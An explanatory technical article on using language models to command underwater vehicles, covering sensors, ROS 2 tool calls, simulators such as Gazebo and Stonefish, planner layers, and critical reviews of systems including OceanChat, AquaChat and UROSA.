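# Language-model control of underwater robots: testing in simulation and assurance before field use

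## Background: underwater vehicles, simulators and language models

Language-model control of underwater robots uses a large language model, a neural network that generates text or code, to turn spoken or typed instructions into commands for an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Researchers have built such systems since 2023 and nearly always test them in simulation first, because a mistake at sea can mean losing the vehicle. The example throughout will be the instruction "Go down to 10 metres, move to the turbine foundation and photograph its north side." A human pilot would find this routine, but a robot needs different equipment for each part, and some parts are much harder than others.

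### Vehicles and their sensors

A human pilot steers a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), usually through a cable called a tether. The vehicle may carry a video camera, lights, sonar and an arm for cutting lines or attaching lifting hooks, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no tether and runs a mission its operators planned beforehand. It stores its data on board until it surfaces, as NOAA's *Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* explains. Piloting by hand is still the most common method, used in over 75% of subsea deployments according to a figure cited in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024).

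The distinction between the two is less clear in research. Many experiments use the BlueROV2, a small ROV, with software in place of the pilot. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) reports a harbour trial in Marseille in which a learned controller steered a BlueROV2 while an Ethernet cable carried the vehicle's measurements up and the controller's commands down.

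Such a vehicle moves using thrusters, which are electric motors with propellers. If enough of them point in different directions, the vehicle can move along and turn about each axis independently. A pressure sensor measures depth, since water pressure rises by about one atmosphere every 10 metres, so "go down to 10 metres" is the easy part of the example. An inertial measurement unit measures rotation and acceleration, and a compass measures heading.

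A Doppler velocity log (DVL) measures a vehicle's speed over the seabed. It sends sound pulses downwards along several slanted beams and measures the change in the frequency of the echoes. If the vehicle moves along a beam at speed v, the echo of a pulse of frequency f shifts by about 2fv/c, where c is the speed of sound in water, roughly 1,500 metres per second. Combining three or more beams gives the velocity in all directions. Software can add up these velocities over time to estimate position, but the errors add up too. A constant error of one centimetre per second becomes 36 metres after an hour, enough to miss a turbine foundation. Sonar, which times the echoes from objects, can then find the foundation at ranges where the water is too murky for a camera to see it. Even the simple command "hover" requires several of these instruments at once, and Abdullah and colleagues list the inertial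 unit, the DVL and the depth sensor.

### Why work under water is hard

Satellite positioning fails a short way below the surface because water absorbs the signal. A support vessel can locate the vehicle by sound, and the Marseille team did so to within a metre, though only inside a limited radius. Wi-Fi and other radio links also fail or degrade badly. Islam, Ho and Sattar (2017) point out in *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Mission Parameters in Underwater Human-Robot Collaboration* that operators must therefore interrupt the mission and bring an untethered robot to the surface to change its task.

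Sound carries through water, but acoustic links move far less data than radio, and a message takes a second to travel 1.5 kilometres, with another second for the reply. Most of these links cannot carry live video. A language model on a shore server therefore cannot follow an untethered vehicle's camera feed, so it must either run on board or finish its work before the dive.

Cameras are also limited underwater. Water absorbs and scatters light by amounts that depend on the wavelength. *Machine Vision for Improved Human-Robot Cooperation in Adverse Underwater Conditions* (Islam, 2021) describes how this distorts images in ways that software struggles to undo. Lamps provide limited help because suspended particles reflect their light back into the lens. Moving closer improves the image, but near a steel structure in a current it also increases the risk of collision. To photograph the north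 side, as in the example, the vehicle must hold a position north of the foundation and face south, while the mass of steel beside it can disturb a magnetic compass.

Failures are more serious underwater than on land, and much of the harm is lost time. In *OceanChat*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2023) give one reason for simulating first, which is that a vehicle running an untested algorithm may drift into unexpected areas or abort its mission. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) draw on experience at NATO's maritime research centre and report that the main bottleneck in many sea trials is working out what state the vehicle is in and what caused the trouble. Their examples are minor faults, such as an instrument's software restarting, the acoustic link weakening, or the DVL losing its echo from the seabed now and then. An operator can cope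 with any one of these, but in combination they make the vehicle's position doubtful.

### The software behind a simple dive

The first clause of the example, the descent to 10 metres, is enough to show what each piece of software contributes.

Despite its name, ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a layer through which a robot's separate programs exchange messages. The depth sensor's program, for example, publishes readings on a named channel, called a topic, and any other program can subscribe to it. A program that needs a quick answer calls a service. For a job that takes time, it starts an action, which reports progress and which the caller can cancel. The ability to cancel is important during a descent. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses services for tasks such as computing a path around a structure and actions for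 following that path.

The autopilot holds the depth. It receives a setpoint, here 10 metres, and compares it many times a second with the measured depth d. A common rule computes the vertical push u from the error e = 10 − d:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term pushes harder the further the vehicle is from its target. The second builds up to counter a steady disturbance, such as a slightly buoyant hull, and the third damps the approach so that the vehicle does not overshoot. The engineer chooses the three constants. The autopilot then divides the push among the thrusters. A language model would be far too slow to do any of this, so at most it supplies the target value of 10.

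Gazebo is an open-source robot simulator that models the hull and the water. It takes the thruster outputs, uses equations of motion to compute how the vehicle would move, and sends back the readings that the sensors would have given. Connecting the real autopilot program to such a simulated vehicle is called software-in-the-loop testing. The autopilot runs the same code as at sea, but on an ordinary computer.

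*Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* (2026) describes a recent set-up of this kind. Its Gazebo model of a modified BlueROV2 has all eight thrusters and reproduces the physical vehicle's mass, buoyancy, inertia and drag. PX4, an open-source autopilot, runs in the loop. The simulation and the tank have the same PX4 and ROS 2 interfaces, so the same estimation, planning and control programs work in both. Running these programs in simulation catches many errors with little effort, such as a wrong unit, a command to a nonexistent channel or a mission step that never ends. It does not show that the simulated water behaves like real water.

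Two other simulators, Stonefish and HoloOcean, also recur in this field, and both were made for marine robots. Abdullah and colleagues compared 16 underwater simulators and found that the open-source ones give researchers better access to the physics and sensor models, while the commercial ones offer more scenarios for training pilots. They also judge that existing simulators in general fail to represent turbulent ocean conditions.

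### From an instruction to a tool call

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same loop produces a plan as a list of steps, such as descend, approach, take up position and photograph.

To enable tool calls, the developer lists in the prompt the functions that the model may request, with the name, purpose and inputs of each. The model can then write a structured request such as set_depth(10). This request is only text, so a separate program must read it, match it to a real function and run that function before the vehicle moves.

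In *ChatSim*, an early underwater example, Palnitkar, Kapu and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a short library of Python functions for a simulated BlueROV and instructed it to use no others. When told to move the robot from the origin to the point 15, 25, 0, the model wrote set_bot_position(15,25,0). That function only changes the robot's coordinates in the scene, so the demonstration tested translation from English into code but not the physics of the movement. The paper warns that generated code is prone to errors.

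The same instruction can produce different output on different runs, because the software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. If s_i is the model's score for token i, the probability is

p_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting. A low T concentrates the choice on the highest-scoring token and a high T spreads it out. One different token early on can change everything after it, for instance when "approach" takes the place of "descend" as the first step. A temperature near zero removes most of the variation but often not all of it, since small differences in rounding on parallel hardware can tip a close choice. It does nothing to make the choice correct.

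Ellis and colleagues asked three models that anyone can download and run, Meta's Llama3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whether a given vehicle could inspect a structure and test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect steel from corrosion. They ran each set-up five times. For a vehicle that had everything it needed, GPT-OSS was right in all five runs, Llama3 in three and Qwen2.5 in one. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best current models. Five runs are also very few, since a model that is right 80% of the time would get all five right about one time in three.

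Training rewards a model for likely text, and "descend to 10 metres" reads equally well where the seabed lies at 8 metres. The model generates text without measuring currents or checking that an arm is attached. In a second part of their experiment, Ellis and colleagues removed the arm from the simulated vehicle, so that it could inspect but not test, and withheld the list of capabilities that each mission requires. GPT-OSS was right in all five runs with the list, but in only two of five without it. The typical error was to declare the whole mission possible. Even when a model correctly answered that only part of the mission was possible, it named the wrong missing component.

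Supplying such facts about the vehicle and its surroundings is called grounding. It clearly helped here, though on the fully equipped vehicle Llama3 and Qwen2.5 did worse with the list than without it, with Llama3 falling from five correct runs to three. With so few runs, these declines may be chance, but they are a reason to test whether grounding helps the model that will be used.

### A short history

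Divers commanded robots long before language models could. In RoboChat, which a Canadian group published in 2007, the diver held up a sequence of printed marker cards, each standing for one element of a small command language. Islam, Ho and Sattar objected that divers had to carry a thick book of cards and search through it under water, so they used ten hand gestures instead. A neural network recognised the gestures, and a finite-state machine, a fixed table of permitted next steps, assembled them into commands. It accepted a gesture only after the network had recognised it in 15 consecutive video frames. The system decoded 24 of 30 test sequences from a swimming pool and all 20 recorded on land. *Robust Gesture-Based Communication for Underwater Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes CADDIAN, a language that combined signals divers already knew with new ones, such as pretending to read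 a map to request a survey.

Fixed vocabularies are still in use. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction*, tested seven gestures on a physical robot, which carried out 72 of 93 tasks. In 37 of the 93, the person gestured in air, outside the tank. When they replayed the recordings with every recognised gesture passed straight to the robot, false commands appeared in 32 of the 91 pauses between tasks. Requiring a "hold" gesture first as a safeguard cut this to 7, but missed commands rose from 12 to 28 of the 93. Adding a confirmation step to a language-model system would probably bring a similar trade-off. A fixed vocabulary cannot express "its north side" unless somebody thought to include it in advance.

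Language models removed that limit. *ChatSim* appeared in August 2023, and *OceanChat*, which used GPT-4 as its planner, followed a month later. Both ran in simulation. *Word2Wave* (2024) instead trained T5-Small, a very small model by current standards, to turn instructions into AUV missions, and drew each mission on a map for the operator to check before deployment.

Designs became more elaborate from 2025. *Distributed AI Agents for Cognitive Underwater Robot Autonomy* (Buchholz, Carlucho and colleagues, 2025) divided the work among several agents running as parts of a ROS 2 system. Each agent was a program that gave a language model a role and a set of permitted outputs. Conventional controllers kept the vehicle stable. *UnderwaterVLA* (2025) combined camera images and language, and reached the named object in four of five real trials. The paper compares this result with a 60% baseline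 from simulation, but five trials in different conditions can hardly support that comparison.

Ellis and colleagues' system comes closest to the example instruction. It ran entirely on a laptop, including the language model, and inspected a wind turbine in Stonefish. The operator could approve or edit every tool call. Given a sound four-step plan and no faults, GPT-OSS made only the four calls required. Qwen2.5 averaged 7.4 calls and needed human correction 3.4 times per mission. Llama3 produced malformed requests so often that the researchers left out its results.

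Abdullah and colleagues classify executing missions from natural language as research-stage technology, much less mature than joystick control and waypoint navigation. Celi and colleagues go further and would keep current models out of direct control and mission execution, citing invented facts, inconsistent output and weak reasoning about cause and time. They would have the model explain faults and compare plans, while the operator and validated planning tools make the final decision. They do not rule out a larger role for models later.

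## Choosing what the language model may command

A developer who connects a language model to an underwater vehicle has to decide which of the model's outputs can move the vehicle. The options range from setting the force of a single thruster to writing suggestions that an operator can ignore. Most later decisions depend on this one, because it determines how quickly the model must respond and which of its mistakes other software can catch.

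### Levels of authority

The table lists seven levels, from the least abstract to the most, with examples from the turbine instruction.

| What the model outputs | What it must get right | How soon it must answer | What conventional software can still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster forces | The vehicle's present motion, its dynamics and the share of each thruster | Many times a second | Very little, beyond capping the force |
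| Setpoints, such as a depth of 10 metres | The value, its unit and its reference point, and when to change it | Within a second or so near obstacles, longer in open water | Currents, buoyancy, overshoot and values outside a limit |
| Macro-actions, such as "descend" | The choice and order of movements, and often how long each lasts | Before the present movement ends | The execution of each movement, and any movement towards a detected obstacle |
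| Tool calls, such as inspect(foundation, north) | The function, its inputs and its place in the sequence | Seconds to tens of seconds, if the vehicle holds position meanwhile | The path, obstacle avoidance, invalid inputs and unmet preconditions |
| Generated code | The logic of the whole program, including branches that nobody has run | Before the program starts | Whatever tests and restricted access can catch |
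| A whole mission plan | Order, feasibility, energy use and the response to a failed step | Minutes, before the dive | Any fault that a plan checker or a simulation can find beforehand |
| Advice to an operator | The facts, and how certain they are | As long as the operator can wait | The operator's own command, which passes through the usual checks |

The time limits in the upper rows depend on the vehicle's speed v, the range R at which it detects an obstacle, and the distance s it needs to stop. The model has (R − s)/v seconds to react. In murky water with 2 metres of visibility, it has three seconds if the vehicle moves at half a metre per second and needs half a metre to stop. *AquaChat* (Akram, Ud Din and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 took between 2.7 and 47.7 seconds to plan inspections of a fish-farm net. A vehicle that kept moving at half a metre per second during the longest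 planning time would travel about 24 metres. Newer models may answer faster, but a slow network or a small on-board computer can still delay them. Collision avoidance should therefore stay with conventional software, whichever level the developer chooses.

A more abstract interface is not always safer. Generated code sits high in the table, yet a program with unrestricted access to ROS 2 can publish thruster commands directly. The control a tool call gives the model depends on the function it calls. set_thruster(3, 0.8) gives the lowest level of control, and inspect(foundation, north) a fairly high one. To find out what a model may command, a reviewer has to read the list of functions and check which channels each one writes to.

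The level at which the model commands the robot also affects which mistakes go uncorrected. A depth controller can correct for a current or a buoyant hull without help from the model, but it cannot correct a well-formed command that sends the robot to the wrong side of the foundation. Every layer below the model will carry out that command accurately.

### From the sentence to the thrusters

Suppose the developer offers the model four functions: set_depth, locate, go_to and take_photo. For the first clause of the instruction, the model writes a request to run set_depth with the input 10. The wrapper, a small program that runs when the model calls the function, checks that 10 is a number and within the depth limits for the vehicle and site. It then fills in a ROS 2 message with a target position, a time stamp and the name of a coordinate frame. By ROS convention the vertical axis points up,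 so the target becomes z = −10. In PX4, the autopilot in the BlueROV2 set-up described earlier, the vertical axis points down, so another program must convert −10 back to +10. If either program gets the sign wrong, the vehicle heads for the surface.

The autopilot now has its setpoint. With the vehicle at 2 metres the depth error is 8 metres, and the control rule given earlier turns that error into a downward push, capped at what the thrusters can deliver. The autopilot then solves

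τ = B·f

for the thruster forces f. Here τ lists the forces and turning moments that the controller wants, and the matrix B records where each thruster sits and which way it points. On a vehicle with four vertical thrusters placed symmetrically, a push of 40 newtons becomes 10 newtons from each. The autopilot converts these forces into motor signals without any further input from the language model.

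The second clause depends on the foundation's location, which the model does not have. The locate function should supply it from a chart or a sonar detection. Without such a function, the model may output made-up coordinates, and the autopilot will steer to them.

For the photograph, suppose that the foundation is 8 metres across and the camera needs a gap of 3 metres. The vehicle must then hold a point 7 metres north of the centre and face south. On a compass south is 180 degrees, but ROS measures angles anticlockwise from east, which makes south −90 degrees. If a wrapper passes 180 through unconverted, the vehicle will hold the right position but face west and photograph open water, and no controller will report an error. It is safer to let the model name a side in words and have tested code do the conversion.

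*Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement for ROS robots in general. In ROSA, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the language model reasons about a request, calls a function, reads the result, and repeats until it can answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Developers can add functions for their own robot and exclude chosen topics and services from the model's tools. The paper illustrates how ROSA works with sample conversations involving a walking robot outdoors, a snake-like robot in a laboratory and a wheeled robot in simulation, but it gives no success rates.

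In the printed code, one function takes a camera angle in degrees and converts it to radians, so the model doesn't have to. Another makes the walking robot stand by publishing the equivalent of a joystick button press, then returns a message that the robot is standing. Publishing on a topic brings no reply, and the printed version omits the validation step, so the function would return the same message if the robot had fallen over. A set_depth wrapper should therefore wait for a measured depth close to 10 metres before it returns a success message, because the model will treat whatever the function returns as fact.

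Two of the conversations show how much the robot's behaviour depends on the functions available to the model. When the operator told the snake-like robot to move towards a rock in the corner, the model had no way to find the rock, so it replied that it could not do so and suggested that the operator supply coordinates. In the other conversation, the operator told the simulated wheeled robot to go forward as far as it could. A scan found an obstacle about 4 metres ahead, the operator agreed to proceed, and ROSA moved the robot 4 metres. Royce and colleagues report no collision, but the conversation shows no safety margin. A minimum clearance built into the movement function would have ensured one without relying on the model.

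*A robot operating system framework for using large language models* (Mower, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) describes a related design called ROS-LLM. It converts the model's output into a sequence, a state machine or a behaviour tree, then runs the corresponding ROS actions and services. A sequence is the simplest of these structures. A state machine adds rules for moving between steps, and a behaviour tree keeps testing conditions during the mission and switches to a fallback when one fails. Users can also add new actions by demonstrating them. The researchers obtained all their results with open-source models, on tasks that included rearranging objects on a table and supervising a robot remotely.

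The choice of structure affects how an underwater vehicle responds when something goes wrong. If the DVL loses the seabed halfway to the foundation, a bare sequence contains no instruction for what to do next, whereas a behaviour tree can include an instruction to hold position. But if the language model writes the tree, it also writes this fallback, and someone has to check the fallback as carefully as the rest.

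Hardware limits the choice too. Royce and colleagues calculated that a model with 70 billion parameters needs 43 gigabytes of memory even when heavily compressed, at a time when the largest consumer graphics cards had 24. An untethered vehicle that must carry its own model may have to use a much smaller one. Royce and colleagues expect open-source models to work well if the list of permitted actions is short and well defined, which is another reason to keep it that way.

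### Putting a planner between the model and the vehicle

A wrapper checks one call at a time, so it cannot verify that the calls arrive in a sensible order. *OceanChat*, *OceanPlan* and *AquaChat* all use a conventional planner for this.

Yang and colleagues tested *OceanChat* in HoloEco, a simulator they built on HoloOcean, using a model of the EcoMapper AUV. They told the system to go through an underwater canyon. The system had the positions of the canyon's two ends but no map of its interior.

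At the top level, GPT-4 turns the sentence into a goal, which consists of a starting state, an end state and a set of actions to use. It does not decide the order of the actions. For the canyon, it selected five: perceive the surroundings, turn left, turn right, move forward, and check.

A task planner at the middle level enforces the order of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which it makes true or false. The vehicle can move forward only after it has perceived its surroundings and turned. After it moves, the check is the only action whose preconditions hold, and the check makes a new perception step possible. The vehicle must therefore perceive, turn, move and check repeatedly, in that order. The planner cannot produce a plan with two forward moves without a perception step between them, whatever GPT-4 wrote.

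The lowest level works out how far to turn and how far to go. It treats the vehicle as a point at position (x, y) with heading θ, forward speed v and turning rate ω:

dx/dt = v·cos θ, dy/dt = v·sin θ, dθ/dt = ω

A standard search algorithm, A*, then looks for the path that minimizes a combination of the distance moved and the distance left to the far end of the canyon. The algorithm counts any region the sensors have not yet observed as an obstacle. If the range sensors show a danger of collision at the next check, the task planner produces a new plan. These equations leave out depth, which EcoMapper holds roughly constant, and the system treats currents as negligible.

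Yang and colleagues compared this design with two shorter pipelines, averaging over 10 simulated runs. In the first, GPT-4 wrote the task sequence itself, which took the least computation time, but the plans ignored physical constraints and were usually worse. In the second, GPT-4 guided the motion planner directly, without a task planner. The full system had a success rate comparable to the second pipeline's and needed only 30% of its computation time. With 10 runs, each run changes the success rate by ten percentage points, so "comparable" could hide a sizeable difference. The time saving makes sense because the motion planner no longer has to search long combinations of small movements. Yang and colleagues also say the full system can guarantee an executable plan, but that guarantee covers at most the logical order of steps. If the perception software wrongly reports that it has seen the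 way ahead, the task planner will allow the move.

*OceanPlan* (Yang, Zhang and Hou, 2024) extended the design to searches for an object at an unknown position. A vision model describes the scene in words, and the language model uses the descriptions, a record of places already visited and a file of marine facts to choose where to look next. A learned controller replaces A*. It selects a basic movement, such as "turn left", from the camera image. The researchers trained it by trial and error in 5,000 simulated episodes.

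The largest change is a replanner that sends each problem to the level able to solve it. If the vehicle suddenly accelerates sideways, the motion planner steers it the other way. If the vehicle slows down markedly, the task planner drops the mission and brings the vehicle to the surface to send a rescue signal. If a plan ends without finding the target, the language model generates a new idea. This division makes sense under water because the language model, the slowest component, handles only problems that can wait.

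To measure what each level contributed, the researchers removed one at a time, again with 10 simulated runs. Without the language model, a search for a sunken warship took about three times as long, and a search for an underwater glider near a coral reef took about twice as long. Without the task planner, the language model wrote invalid plans in 6 of 10 runs for the warship and 7 of 10 for the glider. One of these plans added a navigation step after the vehicle had closed in on the warship, and the vehicle hit it.

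Both comparisons somewhat favour the full system. When Yang and colleagues removed the language model, the vehicle picked a random direction whenever the target was out of view. A regular search pattern would have been a fairer baseline. Their times also exclude the response time of the language and image models. When they removed the task planner, they did not give the language model the preconditions and effects of the actions, so the 6 and 7 failures reflect missing information as well as the missing planner. A model with these rules in its prompt might have done better.

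The learned controller shows that the lower levels need testing too. Its training deducted 0.1 points for each time step and 0.1 for a collision, and awarded 10 for reaching the goal. Because a collision was penalized no more than one extra time step, the system probably needs the forward range sensor it uses to steer away from obstacles.

*AquaChat* applies the same three levels to fish-farm nets, and Akram and colleagues added a comparison with a planner built from hand-written rules. They gave both planners ten commands in Gazebo. For five clearly worded commands, such as a spiral inspection at 3 metres, GPT-4 always produced a valid plan, and the rule-based planner did so in 90 to 100% of attempts. The other five were looser, such as "Can you check for holes in the net?" The rule-based planner handled none of these, while GPT-4 succeeded in 65 to 90% of attempts, averaging 71%.

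The paper does not give the number of attempts behind each percentage, but the percentages are all multiples of five, which would be consistent with 20 attempts per command. It scores execution separately, and nine of the ten commands succeeded at least 90% of the time. The exception was a request to scan the whole cage in high detail and report defects. GPT-4 planned it correctly 90% of the time, but execution succeeded only 60% of the time. If the 60% covers only runs with a valid plan, the command worked from start to finish about 54% of the time.

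A language model is most useful for loosely worded commands, since clear ones hardly need it, but GPT-4 got roughly three in ten of the loose commands wrong. The rule-based planner often failed to recognise a command, which leaves the vehicle where it is, whereas a wrong plan from the language model moves it. A developer could use rules for the commands they recognise and a language model for the rest, with a request for confirmation whenever the language model is used.

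Some of GPT-4's trouble may come from its prompt, which tells it to stay 3 metres from the net but includes an example plan that uses 4 metres. Royce and colleagues found with ROSA that contradictory prompts led to inconsistent responses. Such contradictions are easy to miss when several people edit a long prompt.

Akram and colleagues also put a real ROV, a Blueye Pro, in a pool beside a net about 2 metres wide and 3 metres high. The ROV followed a predefined zig-zag path, and the plots show that its depth roughly matched the path. This pool trial tested the vehicle's control but not the language model's planning.

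### UROSA: several models and a safety parser

UROSA (Underwater Robot Self-Organizing Autonomy), the multi-agent system mentioned earlier, gives language models much more to do. Buchholz and colleagues took inspiration from ROSA, which puts one model between an operator and existing functions, but they spread decisions over several models. A commander agent divides the mission into subtasks. Other agents interpret camera images, plan movements, diagnose faults, write code or update a simulated copy of the vehicle to match the real one.

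Each agent's prompt contains its role, the output format, facts about the vehicle and its surroundings, and a method of reasoning. The agents share a database of observations and documents. Software retrieves the relevant entries and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

Before any output becomes a ROS 2 message, a safety parser checks its syntax, compares it with operating rules such as a maximum speed or depth, and blocks it if it fails. This is useful, but the parser can enforce only the rules it has been given. In the turbine example, it would block a request for a depth of 100 metres where the limit is 30. Without a rule about structures, however, it would allow a path that runs into the foundation at a permitted speed and depth.

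The most ambitious part lets the system extend its own software during a mission. If the commander agent finds that a function is missing, it describes the function in words to a code-writing agent, which writes a complete ROS 2 program and a set of tests for it. If the program passes, the system starts it alongside its other programs without requiring a person to read it first.

The paper reports these trials, with the percentages converted to counts where it gives the number of runs:

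| Task | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a surface vehicle and an AUV, joined by a tether, around an obstacle | 25 | 18 succeeded |
| Plan a route for the same pair from a picture of a map | 25 | 16 succeeded |
| Interpret commands for an underwater arm in a tank | 10 | 9 interpreted correctly, all 9 followed by a valid path |
| Write, test and start a new ROS 2 program | 30 | 23 succeeded |
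| Identify disabled thrusters in simulation | 25 | 25 correct |
| Let two AUVs with conflicting routes pass each other in a maze | 40 | No collisions |

In another simulation, an AUV had to return to a pipeline after being pushed to one side. From 2.5 metres away, it took 4.4 seconds when the agent could consult recent images in the database and 12.6 seconds when it could not.

The real trials took place in a tank measuring 3.5 by 3 metres and 2.5 metres deep. In one, the commander agent kept rewriting the image-reading agent's prompt until that agent reported only a chosen target. The average reply shrank from 45 words to 5 over six rounds, which helps an operator but does not involve moving a vehicle. The trial with the arm comes closer to testing command authority. The researchers had put the coordinates of the goals in the prompt, so the trial tested how the agent interpreted language.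 As a test of literal obedience, some of the ten commands did not mention obstacles, and for these the agent ignored the obstacles it had detected and planned a collision. Only one interpretation in ten counted as wrong, so at least some of these planned collisions must have been scored as successes, even though a person who says "inspect goal 2" presumably wants the arm to avoid obstacles on the way.

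In the trials around the obstacle, the agent's final position was 2.6 to 6.4 metres less accurate than that of a conventional A* planner, which is a lot for two vehicles on a 10-metre tether. But A* was given the obstacle's true position, while the agent had to find the obstacle with a camera. Some of the gap comes from perception, and the trials do not show how much.

Buchholz and colleagues use the maze as their test of safety. None of the 40 runs ended in a collision, but the true collision rate could still be about 7%, even if the runs were independent. They were 8 situations repeated five times each, so the rate could be higher. In one situation the vehicles passed only 21 centimetres apart. More importantly, the maze trial tests whether two agents can negotiate. No trial feeds bad commands to the safety parser and counts how many get through, so the parser's contribution to safety is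 unknown. The paper also does not name the language model, which makes the results hard to repeat or to compare with a newer model's.

A sample of the generated code shows why self-written tests are weak evidence. The paper prints part of a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements, which merges two estimates of the vehicle's position. The code assumes that the vehicle stays where it is between measurements, and it sets the variance for movement, Q, to 0.000001 and the variance for measurement error, R, to 0.01. When Q is so much smaller than R, the weight K that the filter gives to each new measurement settles at about

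K ≈ √(Q/R) = 0.01

Each measurement therefore moves the estimate only 1% of the way towards the measured position. At 20 measurements per second, the estimate trails a steadily moving vehicle by about five seconds, or 2.5 metres at half a metre per second. Near a turbine foundation, an error of that size could cause a collision. The program still runs, and it would pass a test with a constant position. The 23 successes in 30 attempts depend partly on tests that the same agent wrote. A person reading the code would probably have caught this problem in minutes.

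### Control authority or support for the operator

The case for UROSA is that conventional software fails in situations its programmers did not foresee, and that an operator may be out of reach when this happens. Celi and colleagues, at NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), argued in November 2026 that current models should instead support operators and hold no control authority. Going layer by layer, they exclude language models from control, mission execution, safety cut-offs, position estimation and managing communications. They think the best use at present is to read logs and alarms and tell the operator what changed first. A model on board could also select the information most worth sending over a slow acoustic link.

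The CMRE paper reports no trials, and UROSA's results support it only weakly. The one perfect score for a single agent came from diagnosing thrusters, which is the support role that CMRE recommends. The lowest came from planning a route, where success on the hardest map fell to 2 runs in 5. However, the diagnosis agent compared the thruster signals it expected with those it observed, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. Disabling a thruster outright also does not test CMRE's hard cases, which are combinations of minor faults that unfold over time.

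UROSA is meant to cope with unforeseen situations, but in its code-writing trials a researcher manually published the request for a new program. The trials therefore measured how well an agent fills a need that a person has identified. It remains an open question whether the commander agent would notice such needs itself, without also reporting needs that do not exist.

CMRE's position also has weaknesses. Advice can do harm, since an operator with ten minutes to decide may follow a confidently worded but mistaken diagnosis. An adviser on shore also can't help an AUV that has lost its acoustic link. The AUV then usually falls back on a fail-safe, such as surfacing, which abandons the mission to save the vehicle. Most owners find that acceptable, so the argument based on unforeseen events is less pressing than it seems, except for vehicles that cannot surface, such as those under ice.

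The argument may also become outdated quickly. Celi and colleagues support their concern about invented facts with a survey from 2023, and *OceanChat* and *AquaChat* used GPT-4, now several generations old. A recent result on land may show how much has changed. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI systems. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the correct container out of two. When Astra read the camera images and issued movement commands directly, the robot succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes. A conventional pipeline, using code written by Astra, succeeded in 30%. When Astra instead chose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of scenes, even though this was the easier test,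 with one object and one container.

This seems to contradict the usual advice to restrict a model to a short list of actions, but it is a vendor's result from one laboratory. With only 20 scenes, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 97%. The two approaches differed in input as well as authority, because one received images and the other text. A model that cannot see where an object lies will choose badly from any list. The robot's existing controller also stayed in place throughout, so "direct" control meant sending it setpoints (target positions or speeds for the hand), not commanding motor forces.

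The conditions also differ from those under water, because an arm bolted to a table does not drift while the model generates a response, and a dropped object does no harm. Toropov reports that the team had to adjust the set-up for the model's slow responses, and that each attempt cost about $5. The result suggests that a poor choice of macro-actions can limit what a capable model achieves, and that a developer should test the list of actions along with the model. It does not justify giving a model setpoint control of a vehicle beside a steel structure in a current.

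The two sides are closer in practice than their conclusions suggest. Celi and colleagues prefer explicit tool calls to freely written commands, and they want every action that affects a vehicle to pass through the existing software and its safety checks. A system would meet most of these requirements if it turned the turbine instruction into calls such as inspect(foundation, north), had a conventional planner check their order, and left the path to the autopilot. It would meet nearly all of them if the operator also approved each call. On present evidence, a first system should give the model no more authority than this. Developers who want to give it more could start by giving it none. On missions that a person pilots, the model can write the calls it would have made, and the developers can compare them with what the pilot did. This would cost little, risk no vehicle, and produce the field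 data that both sides lack.

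## Building the simulated vehicle and ocean

In a simulator, whether a language model's command succeeds depends on the equations chosen for the vehicle and the water. Wrong equations can make a good plan miss the turbine foundation or let a bad plan reach it. Developers therefore need to know roughly what the simulator computes before they count the model's successes.

### The equation of motion

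Most underwater simulators use a form of the equations that Thor Fossen, a Norwegian control engineer, set out in his doctoral thesis of 1991. Von Benzon, Sørensen and colleagues (2022), in *An Open-Source Benchmark Simulator*, applied it to the BlueROV2 Heavy, the eight-thruster version of the vehicle, and published the coefficients. In a steady current the equation reads

M·dν/dt + C(ν)·ν + D(ν_r)·ν_r + g(η) = τ + τ_tether

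Here ν contains the vehicle's forward (surge), sideways (sway) and vertical (heave) velocities and its three rates of turning (roll, pitch and yaw), while η contains its position and orientation.

M is the inertia. The vehicle has a mass of 13.5 kilograms, but it behaves as if it were heavier because it also has to push water aside when it speeds up. The difference, called added mass, is 6.4 kilograms for forward motion and 18.7 kilograms for vertical motion, because the vehicle presents more than twice as much area from above than from the front.

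C contains the Coriolis effects, which appear because the equation expresses velocity along axes that turn with the hull. A vehicle moving forwards at 0.5 metres per second while turning at 0.5 radians per second needs a sideways force of about 5 newtons to follow the curve instead of sliding outwards.

D is the drag. It depends on ν_r, the velocity relative to the water, which is the vehicle's own velocity minus that of the current. For forward motion at a relative speed u, the drag in newtons is

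13.7·u + 141·u·|u|

A current of 0.2 metres per second exerts 8.4 newtons of drag on a vehicle holding still over the seabed and none on a vehicle drifting with the current.

The term g combines weight and buoyancy. With a volume of 13.4 litres, the vehicle weighs about 1 newton more than the fresh water it displaces, so it sinks slowly when the thrusters stop. Sea water is about 2.5% denser and would push the same vehicle upwards with a net force of 2.3 newtons. The centre of buoyancy lies a centimetre above the centre of mass, which turns a tilted vehicle upright, but with a moment of at most 1.3 newton-metres.

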